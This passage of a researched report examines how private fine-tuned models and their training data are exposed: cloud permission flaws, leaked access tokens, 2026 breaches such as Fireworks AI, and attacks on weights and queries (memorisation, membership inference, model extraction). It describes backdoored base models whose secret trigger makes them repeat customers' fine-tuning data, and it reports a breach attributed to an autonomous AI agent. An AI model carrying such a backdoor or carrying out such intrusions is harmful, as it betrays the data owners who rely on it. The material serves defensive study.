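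Google Cloud's method for copying models carries a similar risk, because anyone who takes over the recipient's service agent could use its export rights over the owner's project. Vertex AI uses several service agents. Unit 42 took over the ones for training code and for AI agents, and the one that copies models may be a different one. Even so, an owner should remove the export permission once the copy is finished.

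### What researchers' tests can't show about theft

These studies show that the attacks worked under the conditions the researchers set up. They don't show whether anyone used the flaws to steal a customer's model before the providers fixed them. The providers did fix most of the flaws, which supports the finding that the attacks worked.

Reports about these flaws can be misleading. OECD's *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions* (2026) is based on a test Unit 42 ran with its own malicious agent, though the title suggests a real attack.

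There is limited evidence against earlier theft. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of the Vertex AI Experiments flaw in an assessment included in GCVE (2026), another vulnerability database. Wiz says no customer data was compromised at SAP or Replicate. When Aqua Security asked about earlier use of the bucket flaws, AWS replied that it was still confirming the results of its investigations and would contact any affected customers. Hadad's timeline for the upload flaw covers the report and the fixes, but not whether anyone had used the flaw before.

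A victim might not have noticed such a theft. In the upload attack, the victim's upload appeared to succeed, and the stolen file was in the attacker's project, so any record of who read it would probably have been there too. In the attack on deployed models, the requests came from a Google-managed account in a Google-owned project, and a customer may not have access to logs of those requests. An owner therefore can't rule out a theft just because its own logs show nothing suspicious.

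The tests also don't show how many customers were at risk, and Hadad doesn't estimate how many developers met the conditions for the upload attack. The test file was only 601 bytes, whereas a fine-tuned language model can take up many gigabytes. The larger size probably wouldn't have protected a model, since the attacker could take their time copying it from their own bucket.

The researchers work for companies that sell security products, which gives them a reason to stress how serious a flaw is. However, their tests can understate the danger, because responsible researchers stop before they open other people's data. Wiz, for example, only inferred that it could have reached private models on Hugging Face. Unit 42 downloaded some of Google's internal container images during the *ModeLeak* tests but couldn't determine how much more it could have reached with the same access.

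## How often do leaked credentials and open settings expose private models?

A thief with a working access token can log in as the token's holder without finding a flaw in the cloud platform, and the thief's requests count as legitimate under the owner's policies. People frequently leak tokens, often by leaving them in code they publish. Security companies search public code for these leaks, and their results give some idea of how many private models a stranger could reach.

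### The Wiz scan of leading AI companies

Wiz's November 2025 *Exposure Report* deals most directly with private models. Wiz searched GitHub for secrets (passwords, keys and access tokens) belonging to the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent privately held AI companies. It found at least one verified secret for 65% of them.

The 65% is a share of slightly fewer than 50 companies, because Wiz left out the few with no presence on GitHub. SecurityWeek also describes it as a share of firms "with a GitHub footprint". Wiz doesn't give the exact number, but 65% would be about 30 companies with a leak.

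Many companies already scan the current code in their main repositories, so Wiz searched where those scans usually don't: old versions of files, deleted copies of repositories, the logs of automated jobs, and the personal repositories of employees and outside contributors. It also looked for the keys of newer AI services, which standard scanners often fail to recognise. One company with a leak had no public repositories and only 14 members on GitHub. Another had 60 public repositories and no leak that Wiz could find, so a large presence on GitHub doesn't make leaks inevitable.

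Many of the leaked secrets may have been unrelated to model weights. The 65% figure covers any verified secret, including a key to ElevenLabs' own service left in a plain-text settings file. Wiz describes only one company, about 2% of those scanned, where a leaked token gave access to private models. The true share may be higher, because Wiz published only a few examples.

Neither percentage applies to organisations in general, because the companies on the Forbes list specialise in AI and probably hold far more AI-related tokens than a hospital that has fine-tuned one model. Wiz also doesn't report whether anyone else found these tokens or used them to take a model.

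Almost half of Wiz's warnings to companies about leaks either never reached them or got no reply. Many companies had no official channel for such reports. Others, including ElevenLabs and the AI software company LangChain, fixed their leaks promptly.

### How one token exposed a thousand models

Wiz found a company's Hugging Face token in a deleted fork, a copy of a repository that a developer makes to work on separately. Wiz could still retrieve the token after the fork was deleted, and it gave access to about 1,000 private models. The company did not allow Wiz to name it.

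Wiz also found several employees' keys for Weights & Biases, a service that teams use to record training runs. These keys exposed the training data of many private models. Owners may lock the bucket that holds their training data but forget that their training software sends some of it to an outside service with its own logins and permissions.

A single leaked token can expose many models because it carries its owner's permissions, unless the owner has narrowed its scope. Suppose a company shares models with five partners and keeps each partner's models in a separate resource group on Hugging Face. Each partner's engineers can reach only their own group, but the company's lead engineer maintains all the models and belongs to all five groups. If the lead engineer's read token leaks, whoever finds it can download all the models, because Hugging Face checks the lead engineer's permissions, which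 cover every repository.

The theft is also hard to spot afterwards, because the log records a download by an engineer who downloads models every day. An unfamiliar network address or a sudden run of hundreds of downloads could reveal the thief if someone is watching for them, but a thief who wants one model can take it in a single ordinary-looking request.

### How many tokens leak and how long they work

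GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked secrets, found 28.65 million new ones in code published on GitHub during 2025, 34% more than the year before (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 2026). About 1.3 million were for AI services, an increase of 81%. According to GitGuardian's blog, Hugging Face keys leaked more than 130,000 times, about as often as in 2024. Leaks of Weights & Biases keys rose by 114% according to the report and by 200% according to the blog.

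These counts are weak evidence of how many private models were exposed. Many Hugging Face keys probably belong to students and hobbyists who have no private models, and some will have stopped working before anyone found them.

Valid leaked keys tend to keep working for years. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022. More than 64% still worked, down from nearly 70% a year earlier. (A heading in the report overstates this as 64% of all secrets leaked in 2022.) If a token leaked four years ago carries all of an engineer's permissions, it also gives access to any models the engineer has gained access to since, including ones that didn't exist at the time.

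Deleting the file that contains a leaked token rarely solves the problem. GitGuardian studied data from 6,943 computers that malicious software had searched for secrets and found that each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. The owner has to revoke the token, which makes every copy useless.

Training data can also contain secrets. Truffle Security, a company that makes a secret scanner, searched every public dataset on Hugging Face and found 221,303 different working credentials in 6,003 datasets (Ayrey, 2026, *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*). Some were for storage buckets, and others gave administrator rights over cloud accounts. A company that publishes a dataset but keeps its model private could therefore expose the credentials for the bucket where the model is stored.

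### Systems left open

Sometimes a stranger can get in without a leaked credential because the owner never set a proper one. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026) reports a Wiz scan of LiteLLM, a program that organisations place between their own software and the AI models it uses. LiteLLM stores the organisation's keys to each model provider. Wiz found 3,074 LiteLLM gateways open to the internet, and 294 of them accepted the example administrator key.

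Anyone who tried that key could get the provider keys stored in the gateway. In tests, Wiz could also use the gateway to gain permissions in the cloud account behind it. If those permissions covered a storage bucket containing model weights, a stranger could have copied the model. The rate of nearly 1 in 10 applies only to gateways open to the internet, and organisations that leave a gateway open may also be careless about its key.

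OECD's *Sensitive Data Exposed by Unsecured AI Systems* (2024) describes an earlier scan in which the company Legit Security found hundreds of unprotected model servers and databases that exposed emails, financial records and access keys. The owners have since secured most of them. Neither scan looked for weights in public buckets or open model registries, so they don't measure how often owners expose models that way.

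### When the hub itself loses the tokens

Even a careful owner's token can leak from a third-party service that stores it. Developers use Hugging Face Spaces to host applications and store the secrets those applications need. In May 2024, Hugging Face's *Space secrets leak disclosure* announced that someone had gained unauthorised access to Spaces and might have read some of these secrets. The company revoked the Hugging Face tokens among them and advised users to replace their other keys. ITPro's *Hugging Face issues warning after detecting 'unauthorized access' to its Spaces platform* reported that the number of people affected was unconfirmed.

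Hugging Face also removed tokens that belonged to an organisation, which made it easier to trace who had done what. It planned to retire the broad read and write tokens "in the near future", once fine-grained tokens could do everything they did, but it still offered the broad ones two years later.

A second intrusion followed in July 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026), the attacker used a malicious dataset to run code on Hugging Face's machines and then collected credentials for its cloud systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to some internal datasets and no sign of tampering with public models. These findings don't show whether the attacker read any private models. When Hugging Face published the notice, it was still investigating whether customers' data was affected.

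### What thieves do with stolen keys

In October 2026, criminals stole keys from AI companies on a large scale. *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) reports that at least nine platforms for building and running AI software disclosed security incidents that month. The count later rose to 15, according to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*.

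The thieves mostly wanted to run well-known AI models at someone else's expense or sell that access, a crime known as LLMjacking. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes an underground service that offers unlimited use of leading models for about $60 a month. At Railway, an application host, the intruder searched customers' stored settings for names matching AI providers' keys. A service that resells access to leading models would have little use for one fine-tuned on a single insurer's claims.

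A stolen key may still give an attacker access to more than they first sought. In one of the intrusions that Help Net Security describes, the attacker went on to search a company's databases for passwords and performed cloud storage operations that investigators linked to data theft.

A stolen key can also give a thief enough time to copy a model's weights before the owner notices. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that Wiz traced two stolen company keys and found that someone had tested both within 30 minutes of the theft. Heavy use of the first key began on the fourth day, with about 800,000 calls to Amazon Bedrock in 30 hours, and heavy use of the second began after a week. LLMjacking eventually alerts victims through a huge bill, but copying a model does not. At one gigabit per second, a 14-gigabyte model takes about two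 minutes to download, and an 80-megabyte adapter takes less than a second.

### The intrusions at Fireworks AI

One of the October cases comes close to a confirmed theft of customers' models. Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers, discovered on 6 October 2026 that someone had used its internal credentials to get into some customers' accounts. According to Infobae, the company's first notice said it had found no evidence of access to models, training data or queries.

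Fireworks changed its description of the breach a month later, saying on 9 November that it had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). The company had also suffered a second intrusion on 24 October, through another cloud provider that hosted its development machines.

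Press accounts disagree about which intrusion reached the models. Claims Journal links the models to the first intrusion, while Inc. Russia lists model weights among the data exposed after the second. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the November notice, mentions unfinished model weights and fragments of datasets belonging to a few customers but does not link them to either intrusion.

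Customers were probably still training the models on Fireworks, in which case at least some were fine-tuned models. A version saved late in training can be almost as good as the finished one. But these accounts establish only that the intruders had access to the weights, not that anyone copied a usable model or ran it elsewhere. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes the first attackers as a well-known criminal group motivated by money, and Fireworks connected the breaches to LLMjacking.

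The change between the two notices is a reason to treat early reassurances with caution, because a company that has found no evidence of access to models after three days may not have finished investigating.

Cursor, a coding company that used Fireworks, traced an attack on itself to an access key it had given Fireworks, according to Inc. Russia. The intruder then used credentials from the exposed information to publish a malicious extension. A customer can't revoke a stolen key until it learns of the theft. Notion, which makes workplace software, heard about the incident from Fireworks on 2 November, nine days after the second intrusion, and learned only on 6 November that the attackers might have reached its customers' data.

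## What do shared weights reveal about the training data?

The intruders at Fireworks AI had access to customers' datasets as well as their unfinished models. Someone who has only the weights, whether through file access the owner granted or through theft, doesn't have the training files. But training leaves information about those files in the weights, and researchers have found several ways to recover some of it. How much a person can recover depends largely on how the owner trained the model and whether that person also has the base model.

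### How much an adapter can hold

Tan and colleagues measured in bits how much an adapter can memorise. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words (and have nothing to do with access tokens). It gives every possible next token a probability, and a compression program can use those probabilities to write a text in fewer bits. The more likely the model considers the text, the fewer bits it takes. This number of bits is the text's codelength, −log2 p(x), where p(x) is the probability the model gives to text x. The memorised bits are the saving compared with a model that has no information about the text:

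m(x) = max(0, −log2 Q(x) − codelength(x))

Q(x) is the probability of x under the process that produced it, so an uninformed model needs −log2 Q(x) bits on average to encode x. The max sets the result to zero if the trained model needs more bits than that.

Nobody knows Q for ordinary prose, and a model that has learned English can encode an English sentence in fewer bits without having memorised it. Tan and colleagues therefore trained adapters on random sequences of 64 tokens, with each token drawn from a list of 2,048. Each token takes log2 2,048 = 11 bits, so a sequence takes 704. If the trained model can encode a sequence in 300 bits, it has memorised 404 bits. Knowing one random sequence doesn't help to predict another, so the saving can only come from memory. As a check, they also scored 1,024 sequences that the models had never seen, and found less than 0.25 bits of memorisation per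 sequence.

They then trained on larger and larger sets until the total stopped growing. On a small model with 2.2 million weights, full fine-tuning stored 3.95 bits per weight. LoRA adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable weight. A rank-16 adapter on all the matrices stored 3.4, and a rank-1 adapter stored 2.4.

How much an adapter can memorise also depends on where it sits in the model. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP part, which processes each position separately. With about 37,000 trainable numbers in either place, an adapter on the MLP parts stored 3.06 bits per number and one on the attention parts stored 2.03. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, the figures were 2.27 and 0.53. Practitioners are often advised to adapt the MLP parts because the model then learns its task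 better, but this also gives it more room to memorise training data.

A rank-16 adapter on all the linear layers of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, has 43.6 million weights of its own. At 2.0 bits per weight it could hold 87 million bits, or about 11 megabytes, and at 3.4 bits about 18.5 megabytes. *From LoRA to Language* (Swadha, Shekar and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the instruction documents it studied take roughly 2.5 bits per token to store, beyond the information already in the base model. At that rate, the adapter could hold about 35,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, even at 2.0 bits per weight.

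This is an extrapolation, because Tan and colleagues measured no model above 1.5 billion weights and their readings were still rising slowly when training ended. It is a rough upper limit on what the adapter could hold, not an estimate of how much of an owner's data would leak. It does show that an adapter's small size offers little reassurance, because a few thousand customer letters would fit easily.

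### Secrets planted in the training data

In ordinary fine-tuning, a model may memorise some of its training examples while learning a task. To measure how much it memorises, Tan and colleagues hid secrets in a set of made-up personnel records and trained a small adapter on them. One secret was the question "What is the code of user80400?" with the answer 49. The answer appeared nowhere else, so a model could only get it right from memory.

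The study compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on questions paired with correct answers, raising the probability of each token in those answers. In GRPO, the model generates several answers to each question, and training favours those that earn a reward. In this study, an answer earned a reward only if it began with the correct response.

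Supervised fine-tuning stored an average of 92% of the bits of two-digit codes and 60% of the bits of eight-digit numbers, across secrets that appeared different numbers of times in the training data. When an eight-digit number appeared once, the model stored 4.5 of its 26.4 bits, which reduces about 90 million possible numbers to about 4 million. After 16 appearances, it stored 23.8 bits, which leaves roughly six candidates. An account number that recurs throughout a customer's conversations is therefore much more exposed than one that comes up once.

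GRPO stored none of the secrets. It can only reinforce answers that the model writes, and the model never wrote any of the eight-digit numbers. Even for a two-digit code that appeared 64 times, at most 10 of the 1,536 answers the model wrote in training were correct. The probability of the right code rose slightly but stayed below that of a random guess among all two-digit codes, so the formula counts no memorised bits.

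This doesn't make reinforcement learning safe for all data. When trained on 2,000 addition problems, most of which it could already solve, the model stored about 57 bits specific to the training examples with GRPO and about 193 with supervised fine-tuning. The difference between the methods is greatest for facts that the base model would never guess, which include most private facts. However, many organisations use supervised fine-tuning, the method in Google Cloud's guide to tuning Gemini.

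Tan and colleagues point out that they measured what an adapter stores, not what a particular attacker can extract. An attacker who wanted user80400's code would first have to know that the user and the code existed.

### Writing a document back from an adapter

Swadha and colleagues tested extraction more directly by trying to recover skills from adapters and their base models. A skill is a short document that tells an AI model how to handle some kind of task, such as reviewing code. Developers increasingly convert skills into adapters so that the model doesn't have to read the text each time.

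Their most successful method attaches the adapter to the base model along with a second small adapter, the writer, which they have trained on other pairs of documents and adapters. The writer makes the adapted model write out the document. For skills not included in the writer's training, the method recovered 39–44% of the key instructions, according to an AI judge that compared each recovered document with the original. When they attached another skill's adapter instead, the figure fell to 1.3–1.5%, so the text came from the adapter and not from guesses about what such documents usually contain.

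Reading the weights without running the model was much less effective. The weights were enough to identify the right document among 237 candidates for all 37 test skills, but a program trained to translate weights into text recovered only about one bit of information about a 1,000-token document. Such a program would have to learn how the whole network uses the adapter's weights, whereas when the adapter is run, the network already does that computation.

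About 39% of the statements in the recovered documents had no support in the originals, and a thief without the originals couldn't easily tell which ones. The percentages also depend on the judge, as a second, more lenient AI judge put the recovery at about 60%.

Results depended heavily on how the researchers trained the adapter. When they trained adapters to recite a document word for word, the writer recovered 90–93% of the prose at rank 64. They trained other adapters only on the base model's answers to requests. The base model had the document in its context when it answered, and the adapter learned to give the same answers without it. From these behaviour-only adapters, the writers recovered 1–2% of the instructions, less than the 8% they scored with the wrong adapter attached.

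The behaviour-only adapters had still learned the skills, giving the base model about half the improvement that the document itself gave. But an adapter trained to recite contains the document's wording, so the writer only has to prompt the model to produce it. With a behaviour-only adapter, someone would have to work out the instructions from the document's effects. The writers had also been trained only on adapters that stored their documents. A writer trained on behaviour-only adapters did slightly better, at about 7%, but it was trained on only 45.

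Swadha and colleagues call the behaviour-only case the common one in practice. For example, an insurer might fine-tune a model on its staff's answers to customers, which follow a confidential claims manual. A thief would probably recover very little of the manual's text, because the manual was never a training target. The staff's answers were training targets, however, so any names or policy numbers in them are in the same position as the secrets that Tan and colleagues planted.

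Someone who studies how the model behaves may also be able to learn the insurer's unwritten or unpublished rules. Swadha and colleagues gave an AI agent both the base model and the adapted one, and had it write instructions based on the differences it saw. One adapter turned software commands into configuration files according to arbitrary conventions. The base model produced exactly the right file 21% of the time with the agent's instructions, but never did when the agent had studied the wrong adapter. In a household game, where any competent player would act similarly, the agent wrote equally good instructions without the adapter. The adapter was most useful for learning rules that nobody could have guessed, which may be the ones a company most wants to keep from competitors.

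### Finding out what the owner trained on

Facts about the training data can be valuable to a thief even without the text itself. A competitor, for example, could benefit from knowing that a model was trained on oncology notes, or that complaints about one product make up half of the data.

Merging the adapter into the base model doesn't prevent this kind of analysis, since anyone with the base weights can subtract them from the merged weights. *PHLoRA* (Vasani, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2025) turns the difference into a working adapter, even when the owner used full fine-tuning.

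They do this with singular value decomposition, a standard technique that splits a matrix into a sum of rank-1 pieces, ordered by size. The largest 32 or 64 pieces form an adapter that works like any other. The method needs no training data or further training.

The researchers developed it to make models cheaper to run, and tested it on fully fine-tuned versions of Amazon's Nova models. The largest 32 pieces captured only 35–44% of the change in the weights (measured by the sum of squares), but the extracted adapters often scored within 1% of the full model. One exception was a question-answering test, where the largest Nova model's share of exact matches fell from 62% to 55%.

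The tests didn't include merged LoRA models, but those should be easier to analyze. A rank-16 adapter changes each weight matrix by a sum of at most 16 rank-one matrices, so decomposing the difference from the base weights can recover the whole change apart from rounding error. The method doesn't work without the base weights.

Someone who has the adapter can look for patterns in its weights. This is hard because many different pairs of matrices B and A have the same product BA, so two files with very different numbers can be the same adapter. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) solved this by using singular value decomposition to put every adapter into one standard form. It then trained a classifier on a large collection of adapters with known training data and tested it on other adapters without running the base model.

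On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.90 at recognising which facial features an image model's adapter had learned from, 0.74 for bird traits, and only 0.61 for the emotions in text used to train Llama-3.2-3B. It was much better at predicting quality, estimating adapters' scores on a set of science questions with an average error of about 0.3 percentage points. Someone with hundreds of stolen adapters for the same base model could use such a tool to pick out the best ones, but would first need a comparable collection to train it on.

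A smaller study, *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (Rane, 2026), tried to identify the general subject of the training data. Rane trained 36 adapters on 18 public datasets in five fields, including medicine, code and mathematics, then tested a classifier on adapters whose datasets were left out of its training. The classifier identified the correct field 42% of the time from simple statistics of the weights, 61% from activations (the numbers the model computes internally), and 64% from the model's outputs, compared with 20% by chance. The weight result isn't firmly established, because its margin of error includes chance. The statistics measured the size of the weight changes but not their direction, which may be why they did poorly.

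In the same study, the classifier used the weights to match adapters to their exact dataset with 100% accuracy, even when Rane had trained some of the adapters on largely different samples of that dataset. If a company's training data came from a source others can also obtain, such as a licensed database, a rival could train its own adapters on the datasets it suspects and see which one matched.

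Someone who can run both the base model and the fine-tuned model can learn more by comparing them. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder et al., 2025) compared base models with versions fine-tuned on a narrow subject by running both on ordinary web text and averaging the difference in their activations over the first few tokens. When this difference was added back into a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, the model began to write recipes and baking manuals in response to unrelated requests, such as one for a joke about a barista. Across 33 fine-tuned models, an AI agent with this information was more than 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than agents that could only chat with the models.

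Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed this trace, but it is a less reliable defence against a later method. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores that the two models give to every possible next token and counted which tokens' scores fine-tuning had raised most often. For a model trained on both baking and computer code, the lists included "Cake", "culinary" and "Script". One list consisted almost entirely of fragments of words in capitals, because the training documents had headings in capitals. The method still found the subject when the training data contained twice as much unrelated text as relevant text.

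Someone with the weights may also be able to estimate how much of the training data covered each subject. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) creates a series of models partway between the base and the fine-tuned weights, and measures at each point whether training on a sample from a given subject would push the weights in the direction that the real fine-tuning took. Subjects whose samples push strongly in that direction probably made up more of the data. On the language model BERT, the estimated shares were off by 4.6 percentage points on average, compared with 15.4 for assuming equal shares. On GPT-2, the error was 10.4 points. These are small, old models, and the method needs labelled samples from the same source as the private data, so it isn't clear how well it would work on a modern chatbot.

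Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) used a similar idea to find a replacement for the private data in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*. They searched public text for passages that would push the base model towards the fine-tuned one. A new model trained on 1,000 of these passages, labelled by the fine-tuned model, sorted news stories with 80% accuracy, compared with 65% when trained on random passages and 88% when trained on the real data. The gain over random passages was smaller for movie reviews, from 55% to 64%, while the real data gave 81%.

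The selected text was a useful substitute for the real data but did not reconstruct it. In the tests with Llama models, it scored hardly any closer in meaning to the real data than random text did. The method would help a competitor who wanted to train another model for the same task, but the competitor would learn almost nothing about an individual customer.

### Checking whether a particular record was in the data

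In membership inference, an attacker who already has a text tries to determine whether the owner trained the model on it. The answer can itself be sensitive. If a hospital fine-tuned a model on letters to HIV patients, anyone who can show that a particular letter was in the training data learns that its recipient has HIV.

A simple test of whether a text was in the training data is to check how well the model predicts it, but some texts are easy for any model to predict. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) corrects for this by comparing the fine-tuned model with its base. The method uses only the places where the fine-tuned model's best guess for the next token is wrong, and measures how fine-tuning changed the log-probability of the correct token. The score is the sum of the increases divided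 by the sum of the decreases, and a high score suggests that the text was in the training data.

Suppose a letter has four such places, with changes of +0.8, +0.5, −0.2 and +0.1. Then P is 1.4, N is 0.2 and the score is 7. A letter the model never saw might have changes of +0.3, −0.4, +0.1 and −0.2, for a score of about 0.7.

Tokens that a model still guesses wrong after training can help reveal what it was trained on. A training step raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. This factor is 0.05 when p is 0.95, but 0.90 when p is 0.10. Memorisation therefore leaves its clearest trace where the text is hard to predict.

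Ilić and colleagues tested this on news articles. They set the threshold so that the test wrongly flagged 1% of the texts that weren't in the training data, and counted how many of the texts that were in it the test found:

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

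LoRA gave much better protection, which fits with its smaller capacity. But the protection shrank as the models grew, and it varied with the data. On a collection of shorter news items, the test found 46.7% of the training texts for the LoRA version of Llama-2. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports that another attack, which looks for short stretches of memorised text, also remained partly effective against LoRA. The paper cites evidence that LoRA isn't a robust defence when the models compared are equally good at their task.

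Stopping fine-tuning early gives only limited protection. In a separate test, Ilić and colleagues fully fine-tuned GPT-2-XL and could identify 54% of the training texts after one pass through the data and 90% after three.

Even a low rate of false alarms can mislead an attacker when few of the texts were in the training data. Suppose a thief has 10,000 letters, 100 of which the hospital used for training. At the rates for Llama-2, the test would correctly flag 99 letters after full fine-tuning, but would also wrongly flag 99 others. After LoRA, it would correctly flag about 18 and wrongly flag 99, so most of the flagged letters would not have been in the training data. With a stricter threshold of 0.1% false alarms, the test would still correctly flag 98 letters for the fully fine-tuned model, with only about 10 mistakes. The test is therefore reliable enough to identify individuals from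 some fully fine-tuned models, but for LoRA models it more often gives only a hint.

Having the weights makes these attacks easier, because the attacker can read every probability. It also helps with extraction, in which the attacker has no candidate text and tries to make the model write out its training data. Attackers often generate a large amount of text and use a membership test to pick out passages that probably came from the training data. Ilić and colleagues expect their test to improve that step, though they didn't try it.

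Fine-tuning may make personal details easier to extract than they were from the base model, according to studies cited in *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026). Fine-tuning datasets are small, and a model often trains on the same data several times. Some of this data can also appear in answers to ordinary queries, even when the user has no access to the weights.

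### Base models altered in advance

An owner who fine-tunes a base model that somebody has tampered with can unknowingly make the training data much easier to extract. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed how the publisher of a base model could later steal the data that others use to fine-tune it.

Before release, the publisher trains the model to respond to a secret instruction. When the instruction includes a given word, such as "What", the model repeats exactly a question from its training data that begins with that word. A company then downloads the model and fine-tunes it on private examples. The model still repeats training questions, but the ones it was trained on most recently are now the company's. The publisher enters the secret instruction with one common opening word after another and collects the results.

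With a fine-tuning set of 5,000 examples, the researchers recovered up to 76.3% of the questions word for word. When they knew which opening words the dataset contained, the figure rose to 94.9%. The attack also worked on LoRA models. The publisher needs only query access to the fine-tuned model, not its weights.

A company would have trouble noticing the alteration because the altered models did as well as the originals on general tests. The researchers considered asking the model, in plain words, to repeat its training data. This gave some warning when the secret instruction was also in plain words, but a publisher could avoid detection by using a meaningless string of letters instead. Training for more passes didn't remove the behavior and could make it stronger.

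The attack depends on the company having trained the model to predict the questions as well as the answers, which makes the model memorise the questions. Zhang and colleagues found that this was the default in several open-source tools, including Hugging Face's widely used TRL library. If the company trains only on the answers, the model doesn't learn to predict the questions the attack relies on, although the answers can still end up in the weights.

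A person who has the weights may not need the secret instruction. They can give the model the marker that opens a user's turn, and it will continue with what it has learned a user would ask. Zhang and colleagues used this to study what their models had learned. They note that an ordinary customer of a chat service can't do it, because the service accepts only complete questions and returns only answers. Those limits don't apply to a recipient with file access. It is unclear how many real questions this would recover from an unaltered model, since they didn't measure it.

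Attackers can also obtain training data by tampering with the code that comes with a base model. Some models need their own code to run, and people often execute it during fine-tuning without reading it. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes altered code that looks for passwords, access keys and similar strings in the training data as the model processes it. Extraction methods that rely on guessing how a sentence begins rarely find such strings, because the strings are random and appear only a few times. Fine-tuning on a company's own machines doesn't prevent this attack, because the altered code runs on those machines too.

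Real training data does contain such details. The same work cites an inspection in which South Korea's privacy regulator found national identity numbers and credit card numbers in the training data of six AI providers. It also cites Canadian regulators, who found sensitive information in conversations used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite filtering and human review.

### Whether weights count as personal data

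If weights contain personal data, an owner in the European Union needs a legal basis under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to share them, just as it would to share the records themselves. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, said in Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous and that regulators must decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract a person's data from it, or obtain that data through queries, by any means reasonably likely to be used. By that standard, a fully fine-tuned model that has memorised customers' details would probably be personal data, while an adapter trained by GRPO on arithmetic would not. The Board also expects a recipient that deploys someone else's model to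 check whether the developer processed personal data unlawfully to make it. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that data with the names replaced by codes can be personal data for an organisation that can identify the people and not for a recipient that can't. That case didn't concern AI models, but by the same reasoning an adapter could be personal data for a recipient who has the base model and the means to extract names from the adapter, and not for someone who can't run it.

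## What can someone copy or learn by querying a shared model?

A recipient with only query access can use the model's answers to train another model to behave like it, and some answers may contain pieces of the owner's training data. The recipient never holds the weights, so it can't compare them with a base model or search them for memorised records.

### How model extraction works

Suppose an insurer fine-tunes a model to sort claims into "pay", "refuse" and "investigate", and lets a partner query it. The partner could copy the model's behaviour in four steps:

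1. It chooses inputs. These could be real claims, public text, or claims that another AI model has made up.
2. It sends them to the insurer's model and saves the answers.
3. It fine-tunes a model of its own, the substitute, on the claims and answers.
4. It gives both models claims that it kept out of the training and counts how often they agree. If they agree on 870 claims out of 1,000, agreement is 87%.

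The insurer may have paid experts to label thousands of claims, while the partner gets its labels for the price of the queries.

A substitute can agree with the insurer's model without being accurate, for example when both wrongly refuse the same kind of claim. A competitor who wants a working product mainly needs accuracy, while someone who wants to predict the insurer's decisions, perhaps to get a false claim approved, needs agreement.

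### What queries reveal about the weights

The substitute has its own weights, which may be very different from the owner's even if the two models nearly always agree. Recovering the owner's weights through queries is much harder, but researchers have recovered one layer. *JUDGESTEALER* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 attack by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues on the final layer of a language model, a matrix that turns the model's internal state into a score for every possible next token.

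The attack works because the internal state is much smaller than the list of scores. If the state has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the scores can vary in only 4,096 independent ways. Someone who collects enough lists of scores can work out the matrix from this pattern, apart from a change of coordinates.

Recovering the final layer would leave the rest of the weights hidden. It would probably reveal little of what fine-tuning added, because owners usually attach adapters to the inner layers.

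### Six attacks on the same model

Earlier studies of extraction are hard to compare because they used different models, data and numbers of queries. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six attacks under matched conditions. The target was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and each substitute started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a smaller model from the same family. The attacker saw only the text of the answers. Most questions came from real chatbot conversations, and the rest came from public test sets.

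The table gives the results after 1,000 queries. Accuracy is the average over six public tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Similarity measures how close the substitute's answers are in meaning to the target's, where 1 is identical and unrelated text scores about 0. Repetition is the share of four-word sequences in an answer that repeat an earlier one.

| Attack | How it trains the substitute | Accuracy | Similarity | Repetition |
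|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | On the target's answers as they are | 61.1% | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| Model Leeching | On the bare answers, without the surrounding text | 61.1% | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| QEDKS | On answers to questions it builds from templates and earlier answers | 59.1% | 0.349 | 0.119 |
| SODA | To prefer the target's answers to the substitute's own | 61.1% | 0.338 | 0.122 |
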